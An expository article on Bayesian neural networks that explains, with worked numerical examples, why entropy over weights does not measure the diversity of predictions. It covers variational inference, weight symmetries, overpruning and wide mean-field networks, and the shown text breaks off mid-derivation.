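# Parameter Space and Predictor Space in Bayesian Neural Networks: Why Entropy over Weights Does Not Measure Diversity of Predictions

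## Bayesian neural networks and two places to describe their uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has a single fixed value for each. Every draw from the distribution gives a complete, working network. If the networks drawn give similar answers to an input, the user has some grounds to trust them, whereas widely varying answers probably mean that the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers can describe this variation in the space of weights or in the space of functions that the weights compute. Most methods work in the space of weights, because weights are what a computer stores and adjusts. However, a distribution can range widely over weights while the networks it produces all predict nearly the same thing. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and about whether training should work on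 the functions directly.

### Weights, predictors and the posterior

A neural network turns an input into an output by alternating weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. Its parameters are the weights in those sums and the biases, which are constants added to the sums. A small network with 8 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and a single output has 501 parameters; large language models have billions. Each setting of the full list of parameters, $\theta$, determines a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, called the predictor. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of $\theta$, and for the small network it has 501 dimensions. Predictor space is the set of functions that the network can compute. Two functions are close in predictor space when their outputs are similar, even if their weights are far apart.

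Bayesian inference begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice gives each weight an independent Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed targets in the data set $\mathcal D$ if the network with weights $\theta$ were right. In regression the usual assumption is that each target equals the predictor's output plus Gaussian noise, so the likelihood falls as the squared error grows. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

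$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The posterior favours networks that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand. To predict the target $y$ at a new input $x$, one does not pick the best of them but averages over all of them, in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal D).$$

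*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) describes the integral as an ensemble of uncountably many networks. In practice, the number of draws $S$ ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise in the data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings differ a little each time and further readings are just as noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduce it. A classifier that has seen one cat and a hundred dogs will misclassify many cats, but training it on more pictures of cats will fix this. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can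 be either kind depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, if house prices depend on the state of the roof and the data set has no column for it, the resulting scatter counts as noise unless that column is added.

For regression the split is simple arithmetic. Suppose that $M$ sampled networks each output a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and let $\bar\mu(x)$ be the average of the means. The total variance is then

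$$\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose five networks all estimate the noise variance at 0.04. At a familiar input, their means might be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, which makes the epistemic term 0.004. At an unfamiliar input, the means might be −1, 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. The average is still 2 and the noise estimate is still 0.04, but the epistemic term rises to 4.5 because it measures only how much the networks' means differ.

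In classification, entropy replaces variance as the measure of uncertainty. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the aleatoric part. This difference equals the mutual information between the output and the weights. Suppose two networks each assign equal probability to cat and dog, while in a second pair one network assigns probability 1 to cat and the other assigns probability 1 to dog. Both pairs have the same averaged prediction, but only the second has epistemic uncertainty.

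Disagreement between predictors can flag an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data. The likelihood depends only on a predictor's outputs at the training inputs, so every predictor with appreciable posterior probability has to pass close to the training targets. Elsewhere the data impose no such constraint, and the predictors can differ. In Valdenegro-Toro's sine curve example of the desired behaviour, a model trained only on inputs between −π and π predicts badly outside that range, and its uncertainty grows there. The signal depends on which predictors are sampled, though. If a method produces twenty near-copies of one predictor, they will agree everywhere, including where they are wrong.

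### The objective that variational inference maximizes

Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. The denominator $p(\mathcal D)$, called the evidence, is the integral of likelihood times prior over all settings of the weights. For the small network above, a grid with only ten values per weight would need $10^{501}$ evaluations. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimization problem. One chooses a manageable family of distributions over weights and searches it for the member $q(\theta)$, the approximate posterior, closest to the true posterior.

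Closeness here means a small KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q[\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\theta)]$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Apply it to $q$ and the posterior, and substitute Bayes' rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\mathcal D)\bigr)=\mathbb E_q\bigl[\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)-\ln p(\theta)\bigr]+\ln p(\mathcal D).$$

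Rearranging gives

$$\ln p(\mathcal D)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\mathcal D)\bigr)+\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{ELBO}}.$$

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the remainder is a lower bound on the log evidence, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Because the left-hand side does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, and we can do this without computing the unknown evidence. If the family contains the exact posterior, that posterior is the unique optimum.

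The ELBO still contains a KL divergence, now between $q$ and the prior, and this splits once more:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-H(q)-\mathbb E_q[\ln p(\theta)],\qquad H(q)=-\int q(\theta)\ln q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The whole objective is then the expected log likelihood, plus the expected log prior, plus $H(q)$. The last term is the differential entropy of the distribution over weights, or parameter entropy. Other things equal, a more spread-out distribution over weights gives a higher objective. Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) observe in *Bayesian Hypernetworks* that only this term encourages dispersion. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its mass on the single most probable setting of the weights. The other two terms limit the entropy, since a very wide $q$ includes weights that fit the data badly and weights that are improbable under the prior.

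Differential entropy is the continuous counterpart of the entropy of a discrete distribution, but unlike discrete entropy it can be negative. A uniform distribution on an interval of width $a$ has entropy $\ln a$, which is about −0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a width of one half. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is negative when $\sigma$ is below about 0.24. A negative value means only that the distribution is concentrated relative to the units of the variable. The entropies of independent weights add, so if each of the 501 weights has its own Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the total is about −443 nats. Doubling every standard deviation raises the total by about 347 nats, regardless of how the network's outputs change.

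### Ways to obtain many predictors

The oldest shortcut is the mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes $q$ as a product of Gaussians, one per weight, each with its own mean and variance, so the small network would need 1,002 numbers instead of 501. This $q$ cannot represent correlations between weights, such as one having to fall when another rises.

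A hypernetwork is more flexible. It is a second neural network $h$ that turns random noise $\epsilon$ into a full set of weights for the first, $\theta=h(\epsilon)$, so each new noise sample gives a new predictor. It can capture correlations and separate clusters of good weights. The entropy term is difficult to compute because it requires the density $q(\theta)$. Krueger and colleagues made $h$ invertible so that they could compute the density exactly. A general hypernetwork defines what Huszár (2017), in *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions*, calls an implicit distribution, which is easy to sample from but may not have a density that anyone can evaluate. The entropy then has to be estimated from samples.

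Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior without restricting it to a chosen family of approximating distributions. It simulates a particle moving through parameter space over a landscape that is low where posterior probability is high, gives the particle a new random push at intervals, and records its positions. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the exact posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference for less computationally demanding methods. However, it is very slow and sensitive to its settings.

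Deep ensembles are cruder than variational methods but often work better. This approach trains several networks separately, typically five, from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. It requires no prior or entropy term. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single trained network and switches off a random subset of units at each pass, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles have generally outperformed both dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods on benchmarks, though the advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy.

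### When the choice of space matters

With exact Bayesian inference it does not matter. The data bear on the weights only through the outputs, so two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same likelihood. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, state this condition formally and note that the usual Gaussian and categorical likelihoods satisfy it. A prior over weights also induces a prior $P$ over predictors: draw $\theta$ and look at $f_\theta$. For any set $B$ of predictors,

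$$P(f_\theta\in B\mid\mathcal D)=\frac1{p(\mathcal D)}\int_{\{\theta:\,f_\theta\in B\}}p(\mathcal D\mid f_\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac1{p(\mathcal D)}\int_B p(\mathcal D\mid f)\,dP(f).$$

The middle expression applies Bayes' rule to the weights and then maps them to functions. The one on the right applies Bayes' rule directly to the functions. The two are equal, and so are their averaged predictions. So HMC, if run long enough, also samples the exact posterior over predictors, even though it moves only through weights. The equality assumes that both routes use the same prior. Someone who works with functions may prefer a different prior, which would change the predictions.

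Approximation breaks the tie. When no member of the chosen family matches the posterior, the optimizer has to settle for some mismatch, and which mismatch it accepts depends on where one measures the divergence. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the divergence between two distributions over predictors never exceeds the divergence between the distributions over weights that generate them. The expected log likelihood is the same in both spaces, so for a given $q$

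$$\text{ELBO on weights}\;\le\;\text{ELBO on predictors}\;\le\;\ln p(\mathcal D).$$

The gap on the left is a penalty for distributing probability differently from the prior among weights that compute the same function. For instance, a toy network of Krueger and colleagues outputs $a\cdot b\cdot x$, so $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ give the same line. An approximate posterior that covers only one of the two is penalized in parameter space, although the omission does not make its predictions worse. Removing the penalty introduces other problems. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) names two: the space of functions is infinite-dimensional, and the prior on it is defined only implicitly, through the prior on the weights.

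In *Implicit Variational Inference*, Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020) trained hypernetworks with the divergence measured in parameter space and again with it measured in predictor space. The first approach gave higher parameter entropy, while the second gave higher predictor entropy, which is the differential entropy of the sampled predictors' outputs at a chosen set of inputs. They concluded that variety among parameters, as measured by entropy, "does not mean a diversity of predictors". In their discussion they go further and see evidence of "no direct relation" between the two entropies. The second claim needs more evidence than the first. One clear counterexample is enough to show that high parameter entropy does not guarantee varied predictions, but showing that it is a poor guide in general would take results from many methods and data sets, because the two entropies could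 still rise together most of the time.

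## How weight entropy and predictive diversity come apart

The smallest counterexample has two weights, and a reader can check every number in it by hand. Take the linear predictor

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

give each weight an independent standard normal prior, and suppose that every training input has $x_1=x_2$. This happens when a data set contains the same measurement twice, say a temperature from two sensors that always agree. The data then bear on $w_1+w_2$ and carry no information about $w_1-w_2$. Raising the first weight by 5 and lowering the second by 5 leaves every training output where it was.

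To get round numbers, let there be 99 observations at the input (1, 1), with noise variance 2 and targets that average zero. In Bayesian linear regression precisions add up, precision being the reciprocal of variance. The prior supplies a precision of 1 in every direction, and the data add 99 along $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$. The exact posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 0.01 in that direction and variance 1 along $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, where the prior still stands. Drawn in the plane of the two weights it is a tilted ellipse, ten times as long as it is wide. Its entropy is

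$$H=\ln(2\pi e)+\tfrac12\ln(0.01\times 1)=0.535\ \text{nats}.$$

A mean-field approximation cannot tilt, because it treats the weights as independent. The best fit, in the sense of the smallest KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, keeps the diagonal of the posterior's precision matrix, which is 50.5 for each weight, and drops the rest. Each weight then has variance 1/50.5, or about 0.0198, and the entropy is −1.084 nats. Judged by its weights, the exact posterior is clearly the wider of the two. The predictions give a different picture:

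| | Exact posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over weights (nats) | 0.535 | −1.084 |
| Standard deviation of predictions at (1, 1) | 0.141 | 0.199 |
| Standard deviation of predictions at (1.1, 0.9) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Standard deviation of predictions at (1, −1) | 1.414 | 0.199 |

At the training input, the distribution with less entropy gives more varied predictions. At (1, −1), the exact posterior, which has more entropy, gives predictions that are seven times as diverse as the other distribution's. The two distributions give equally diverse predictions at (1.1, 0.9), less than six degrees off the line of training inputs. The entropy over weights does not reflect these differences because it is a single number that adds up the log widths in all directions, regardless of how each direction affects the outputs.

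### The same distribution in other units

Weight entropy can change even when the distribution over predictors does not. Multiplying all $d$ weights by a constant $c > 1$ spreads their distribution over $c^d$ times the volume, which lowers its density by the same factor and raises its entropy by $d\ln c$. Suppose a programmer stores each of the 501 weights of the small network from the previous section at ten times its value and divides by ten before use. Every predictor keeps its old probability, but the entropy rises by $501\ln 10$, about 1,154 nats. Some implementations routinely rescale weights in a similar way, dividing the stored values by the square root of a layer's width.

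For any smooth, invertible change of coordinates $\varphi=g(\theta)$ the rule is

$$H(\varphi)=H(\theta)+\mathbb E_q\bigl[\ln\lvert\det J_g(\theta)\rvert\bigr],$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $g$, so that the determinant measures how much $g$ stretches volume near $\theta$. Multiplication by a constant stretches everything equally, which means that it cannot change which of two distributions has more entropy. A curved change of coordinates can. Suppose one method spreads a weight uniformly over the interval from 1 to 2, and another spreads it over the interval from 10 to 10.5. The entropies are 0 and −0.69. If the program stores the square of the weight and takes the root before use, the entropies become 1.08 and 2.33, and the ranking reverses although no prediction has changed.

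The KL divergence does not change when the weights are rescaled, because both of its densities pick up the same stretching factor, which cancels. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on hypernetworks, similarly points out that entropy carries over properly to continuous variables only relative to bins or a reference distribution. Using the prior as the reference gives the KL term of the ELBO. The choice of units therefore does not affect the full ELBO as a training objective, provided that the prior changes along with the weights, but it does affect $H(q)$ when reported by itself.

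The rule above also requires $g$ to be invertible, and the map from weights to predictors is not. For example, let $\theta$ be uniform on [−1, 1], with entropy $\ln 2$, and let $g(\theta)=\lvert\theta\rvert$. Then $\lvert\theta\rvert$ is uniform on [0, 1] and has entropy 0, but the rule would give $\ln 2$ because the slope of $g$ has size 1 on both sides of zero. The difference of $\ln 2$ is the information about the sign of $\theta$, which is lost under $g$.

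In a network, the weights and the outputs also differ in dimension. The small network has 501 weights, so the derivatives of its outputs at 200 inputs form a 200 × 501 matrix, which is not square and so has no determinant. At 1,000 inputs, the outputs lie on a surface of at most 501 dimensions in a 1,000-dimensional space. They therefore have no density in that space, and their differential entropy is minus infinity.

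One can still split the entropy exactly. *Entropy under disintegrations* (2021) proves a chain rule for general maps, including many-to-one maps: the entropy of the original variable is the entropy of its image plus the average entropy among the points that share an image. But each part depends on the choice of reference measure. For example, when the map takes a point in the plane to its distance $r$ from the origin, the points that share an image form a circle, and the measure on that circle has total mass $2\pi r$. For a network, there is no obvious measure on the set of all weights that compute one function. The KL divergence again avoids this problem because the prior supplies the measure.

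### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

The most obvious redundancy is the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing the same sum in a different order. Fifty hidden units have 50! orders, about $3\times10^{64}$. If a distribution over weights is copied to every order with equal probability, and the copies are well separated, its entropy rises by $\ln 50!\approx148$ nats while its predictions stay exactly the same. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) also lists sign flips. With an odd activation function such as tanh, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. For fifty units, spreading the distribution evenly over these sign flips as well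 adds another $50\ln2\approx35$ nats.

Discrete copies like these add a bounded amount of entropy, but rescaling ReLU units can add an unbounded amount. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. For example, with no bias, the pairs (2, 3), (6, 1) and (0.1, 60) of incoming and outgoing weights all compute $6x$ for positive $x$. In the small network, each hidden unit has eight incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, so rescaling a unit in every network drawn from a distribution multiplies the distribution's volume in weight space by $\alpha^9/\alpha=\alpha^8$. With $\alpha=2$ in all fifty units, the entropy rises by $400\ln2$, about 277 nats, but the distribution over predictors doesn't change. Increasing $\alpha$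 raises the entropy without limit.

In practice, the prior limits how far the weights can be rescaled. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that a Gaussian prior preserves the sign-flip symmetry but breaks the rescaling symmetry. Among all pairs of weights with product $\beta$, the prior favours balanced pairs, in which both weights have magnitude $\sqrt{\lvert\beta\rvert}$.

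Breaking the symmetry this way causes a problem for methods that start from one trained network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss and the precision of the prior. Users often choose that precision by maximizing an estimate of the evidence. This estimate contains the log-determinant of the Gaussian's precision matrix, which is the Gaussian's entropy up to constants and sign. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on which of the equivalent weight settings training reached.

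Their formulas for the one-unit network $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ illustrate the effect. Suppose the squared training inputs sum to the noise variance. At $a=c=1$, the chosen prior precision is 0.41 and the variance of the prediction at $x=1$ is 0.83. Setting $a=3$ and $c=1/3$ gives the same function, but the precision becomes 0.11 and the variance 0.99. Pal and Rai's remedy is to rescale every network to a standard representative before fitting the Gaussian.

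Linear networks have a further freedom. With one input and $M$ hidden units, such a network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x.$$

A linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units, one output and no biases has $2M$ weights, but its predictions depend only on the slope $\beta$, the inner product of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves $\beta$ unchanged. For $M=2$, incoming weights $(1, 0)$ with outgoing weights $(3, 0)$ give slope 3, and so do $(0, 1)$ with $(0, 3)$ and all the rotations in between. A zero-mean Gaussian prior with the same variance $\tau^2$ for every weight gives these settings equal density. Since they also make the same predictions, they have equal density under the posterior.

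Kobialka and colleagues calculate that when the slope is fixed exactly at $\beta$, each weight still has variance $\tau^2$, up to a correction that shrinks as $1/M^2$, and the covariance between a unit's two weights is only $\beta/M$. In a wide network of this kind, the distribution of each individual weight is almost the same as its prior, even though the function is fully determined.

Redundancy also arises when a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weights can then take any values without changing the output. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) use such a unit in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* to give an example of two architectures that differ only trivially. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never exactly zero, so the redundancy is usually approximate, but it can still dominate the entropy. Suppose one hidden unit of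 the small network has all ten of its weights centred on zero. If the outgoing weight has standard deviation 0.001 and the other nine have standard deviation 1, the entropy is about 7.3 nats. If all ten have standard deviation 0.1, it is −8.8 nats. The second distribution has 16 nats less entropy but varies the output ten times as much.

Whether a change counts as redundant also depends on what counts as the output. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) includes an example from classification. Softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into class probabilities, gives the same result when a constant is added to every score. Adding the same constant to every output bias therefore changes the scores but not the probabilities.

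When data are few, these exact symmetries account for only a small part of the weight changes that leave the training outputs unchanged. With 100 training examples and a single output, the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the 501 weights form a matrix with 100 rows. So at any setting of the weights, at least 401 independent directions allow a small step that leaves all 100 outputs unchanged to first order. The direction $w_1-w_2$ in the opening example is one of this kind. Kurle and colleagues find such directions at every node of a network. For a single data point, the $k$ weights entering a node can be shifted in $k-1$ independent directions without changing the node's value.

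### What a divergence on weights charges for

The KL divergence is proof against a change of units, but the redundant directions still enter it. To see how, group the weights by the predictor that they compute. A draw from any distribution over weights then amounts to two draws: first a predictor $f$, then one of the settings $\theta$ that compute it. For the approximate posterior and the prior this gives

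$$q(\theta)=q(f)\,q(\theta\mid f),\qquad p(\theta)=p(f)\,p(\theta\mid f).$$

Divide the first by the second, take logarithms and average over $q$. The product turns into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr)}_{\text{between predictors}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{f\sim q}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta\mid f)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid f)\bigr)\Bigr]}_{\text{among weights that encode the same predictor}}.$$

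In *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) prove this for any reasonable definition of "same predictor". They work in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomly drawn predictor on new data by its training error plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the prior. They present the identity as the ordinary chain rule for relative entropy and claim that only their interpretation is new.

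The last term is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative, and the divergence between predictors is therefore never larger than the divergence between weights. This is the inequality behind the two ELBOs compared in the previous section. It already appears in *Variational Implicit Processes* (2018), and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) proves it in a few lines using only Jensen's inequality. The two divergences are equal when every setting of the weights computes a different function. Burt and colleagues add that they can also be equal when different weights can compute the same function. By the chain rule, the divergences are equal exactly when $q$ distributes its probability among equivalent weights as the prior does.

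So the extra term is the penalty from the previous section for departing from the prior in ways that could not be detected from any data. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, derive the same term for weights related by a symmetry. They show that dropping it leaves the average error unchanged on both training data and new data, and never loosens the PAC-Bayes bound.

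The term also penalizes a distribution that is wider than the prior in a redundant direction, so it is not a reward for entropy. Honavar and colleagues show that the penalty falls to zero if we keep $q$'s distribution over predictors and replace its distribution within each group of equivalent weights with the prior's. Of all the distributions over weights that give the same distribution over predictors, the resulting distribution has the smallest divergence from the prior. The exact posterior already matches the prior within each group, because the likelihood is constant there and leaves the prior's proportions unchanged.

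For hidden-unit permutations, the penalty is about $\ln(h!)$ when the prior treats all $h!$ orders alike and $q$ stays near one of them. With fifty units, that is the same 148 nats as before. The penalty is constant as long as $q$ stays well inside one copy, so it does not affect which $q$ is best. Continuous redundancies matter more because their penalty varies with the width of $q$.

The two-weight example has a continuous redundancy of this sort. If only inputs with $x_1=x_2$ matter, the predictor depends only on the sum of the weights, and their difference is redundant. A zero-centred Gaussian with variance $s^2$ has divergence $\tfrac12(s^2-1-\ln s^2)$ from a standard normal. The exact posterior therefore diverges from the prior by 1.808 nats in predictor space and by nothing in the redundant direction, where its variance is still 1. The mean-field fit diverges by 1.471 nats in predictor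 space and by another 1.471 in the redundant direction. Half of its divergence from the prior comes from being narrow in a direction that has no effect on any relevant prediction.

This penalty also changes which approximation variational inference selects. Another mean-field distribution, with variance 0.01 for each weight, matches the exact posterior's predictions at every input on the line. But its divergence from the posterior on weights is 1.808 nats, all from the redundant direction, compared with 1.619 nats for the fit in the table. Variational inference on weights therefore selects the fit in the table, even though its predictive standard deviation at (1, 1) is 40% too large.

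Kurle and colleagues analyse the same situation with $K$ weights and inputs whose entries are all 1. If every weight has the same variance under $q$, and the prior variance is $\phi$ times as large, the charge is

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\Bigl[\ln\phi+\frac1\phi-1\Bigr].$$

This is again 1.471 nats for $K=2$ and $\phi=50.5$, but it rises to 735 nats for 501 weights with the same $\phi$. Training can avoid this penalty by moving the weights back towards the prior.

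### Redundant on which inputs

The direction $w_1-w_2$ is not redundant in itself, because every pair of weights computes a different function over the whole plane of inputs. For linear models, Burt and colleagues test whether a set of inputs distinguishes all the weights by checking that it contains as many linearly independent inputs as there are weights. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) pass this test, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) do not. When predictors are compared over the whole plane, the mean-field fit has a divergence of 2.942 nats in both parameter space and predictor space, so the extra term is zero. The exact posterior's standard deviation of 1.414 at (1, −1) is then correct, since the data don't constrain the output there, and the mean-field fit's 0.199 is badly overconfident.

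Permutations, ReLU rescalings and the rotations of a linear network leave the outputs unchanged at every input, so variation along them cannot make predictions more diverse. Other directions in the catalogue are redundant only on the training data. For example, a hidden unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$ when all training inputs lie between −1 and 1. It is inactive on the data, so its outgoing weight $v$ does not affect the fit. At $x=7$ the unit contributes $2v$. If $v$ keeps a standard deviation of 1 from the prior, this unit alone contributes a standard deviation of 2 to the predictions there. Users hope to see such variation at out-of-distribution inputs.

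In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) constructed cases of this second sort. For two-layer ReLU networks, they put the prior on a finite list of candidates for the inner weights and computed the distribution of predictions exactly. The thousand candidates combined ten rotations of the hidden activations, ten choices of values that ReLU maps to the same output, and ten choices in the remaining freedom of the weights. The construction gave them all the same training error and the same evidence without using permutation or rescaling. Their predictions differed at new inputs, and for some networks the predictive distribution had several separate peaks. A method that explores only the neighbourhood of one candidate would miss the others and their different predictions.

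Redundancy depends on the inputs, so any measure of diversity among predictors must be defined for a stated set of inputs. Even then, predictor entropy at several inputs can disagree with the spread of the predictions, because it too is the logarithm of a volume. For example, the inputs (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01) are both almost on the training line. At each, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.142 for the exact posterior and 0.199 for the mean-field fit, but the joint entropy of the two outputs is higher for the exact posterior, at −2.68 nats against −4.30. The map from two weights to two outputs is invertible here, so both entropies differ from the weight entropies by the same constant and keep the same ranking. That ranking reflects minute differences between the two outputs.

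Pequignot and colleagues compare predictors through an input distribution $\nu$. They define the distance between two predictors as

$$\|f-g\|=\Bigl(\int\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert^2\,d\nu(x)\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

If $\nu$ covers only the training line in the two-weight example, the weights (5, −5) and (−5, 5) give predictors at distance zero, though the weights lie 14 apart in parameter space. If the two inputs are independent under $\nu$, with mean zero and variance 1, distances between predictors equal distances between weights. More generally, for inputs with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the average variance of the predictions is $1.01-0.99\rho$ under the exact posterior and 0.040 under the mean-field fit. The exact posterior is therefore more diverse on average until $\rho$ reaches 0.98, above which the mean-field fit is more diverse.

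## What variational training does with weights that do not matter

The ELBO on weights penalizes departures from the prior even in weights that do not affect the fit, so training returns these weights to the prior wherever it can. Under a standard normal prior, each returned weight has an entropy of 1.42 nats, compared with −0.88 nats for a weight that the data have narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.1. Much of a trained network's parameter entropy can therefore come from weights that do not affect the fit. Training can even disable some weights so that others can return to the prior.

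### Hidden units that training switches off

*Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) fitted a mean-field network with 50 tanh hidden units to the 13-feature Boston Housing data. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight had settled tightly around zero and the incoming weights were all exactly at the prior. The remaining 11 units produced the predictions, a result the paper calls overpruning.

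The mechanism follows from Bayes' rule. When a unit's outgoing weight $v$ is zero, its incoming weights $w$ are redundant, so the likelihood cancels:

$$p(w\mid v=0,\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid v=0)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D\mid v=0)}=p(w).$$

In a mean-field approximation, the KL term is a sum over individual weights. Each unit here has 13 incoming weights and a bias but only one outgoing weight, so narrowing the outgoing weight's distribution around zero lets the distributions of the other 14 parameters return to the prior.

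Suppose there are 400 training points, a noise variance of 0.1, standard normal priors and a unit whose squared activation averages 0.5. If the unit is switched off, with its outgoing weight centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, it adds $0.5s^2$ to the variance of each prediction, which lowers the expected log likelihood by $1000s^2$ nats. The weight's divergence from its prior is $\tfrac12(s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. The sum of these two terms is smallest at $s\approx0.022$, where it is 3.8 nats. In an active unit with all 15 parameters narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence would be at least 27 nats, so keeping the unit active is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than 23 nats. The switched-off unit adds almost nothing to any prediction, yet it has an entropy of 17.5 nats, compared with −13.3 for the active unit.

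To test whether poor optimization might explain why training switches off units, Trippe and Turner drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, generated 5, 25 or 100 data points from it, and started training at the true weights with very little variance. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data. The sampled functions consisted of a few steps, one for each tanh unit still in use. This certainty is unwarranted, because with so few data the exact posterior would leave most outgoing weights very uncertain. On Boston Housing, the objective improved throughout training, but the fit to the training data improved at first and then worsened.

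They also compared three families of Gaussians, each containing the one before: fixed variances, learned variances, and full covariances within each layer. The largest family had the lowest test log likelihood on all six regression data sets, although on one of them the differences were within the error bars. On the yacht data the scores were −0.70, −1.00 and −2.26, in that order. The full-covariance result is hard to interpret because that model could not use a technique that reduced gradient noise in the other two. The first two families are easier to compare. With fixed variances, training cannot narrow the distribution of an outgoing weight, so it cannot switch units off in this way. But apart from the yacht data, those two families scored about the same.

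### Wide networks that return to the prior

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved a more drastic result in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. For any fixed data set and any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as $M$, the number of units in each hidden layer, grows. The theorem assumes standard normal priors, sums divided by the square root of the number of terms, Gaussian noise of constant variance, and an activation function that has bounded slope and is odd, meaning $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$. Tanh qualifies, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid. Hron and colleagues had shown that the exact posterior instead converges to an ordinary Gaussian process posterior, which fits the data, as the network widens.

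The proof first limits how far the approximation can move. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution, with zero divergence from itself, so the best approximation $q^*$ must have an ELBO at least as high. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)\le\mathbb E_{q^*}[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)]-\mathbb E_p[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)].$$

The right-hand side is at most the difference between a perfect fit and the prior's fit, which stays bounded however wide the network is. For two observations at 1 and −1, a noise variance of 0.1 and one hidden layer of tanh units, the bound is 20 nats.

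The next step is to show that 20 nats buy less and less as the width grows. With one hidden layer and no final bias, the mean prediction is

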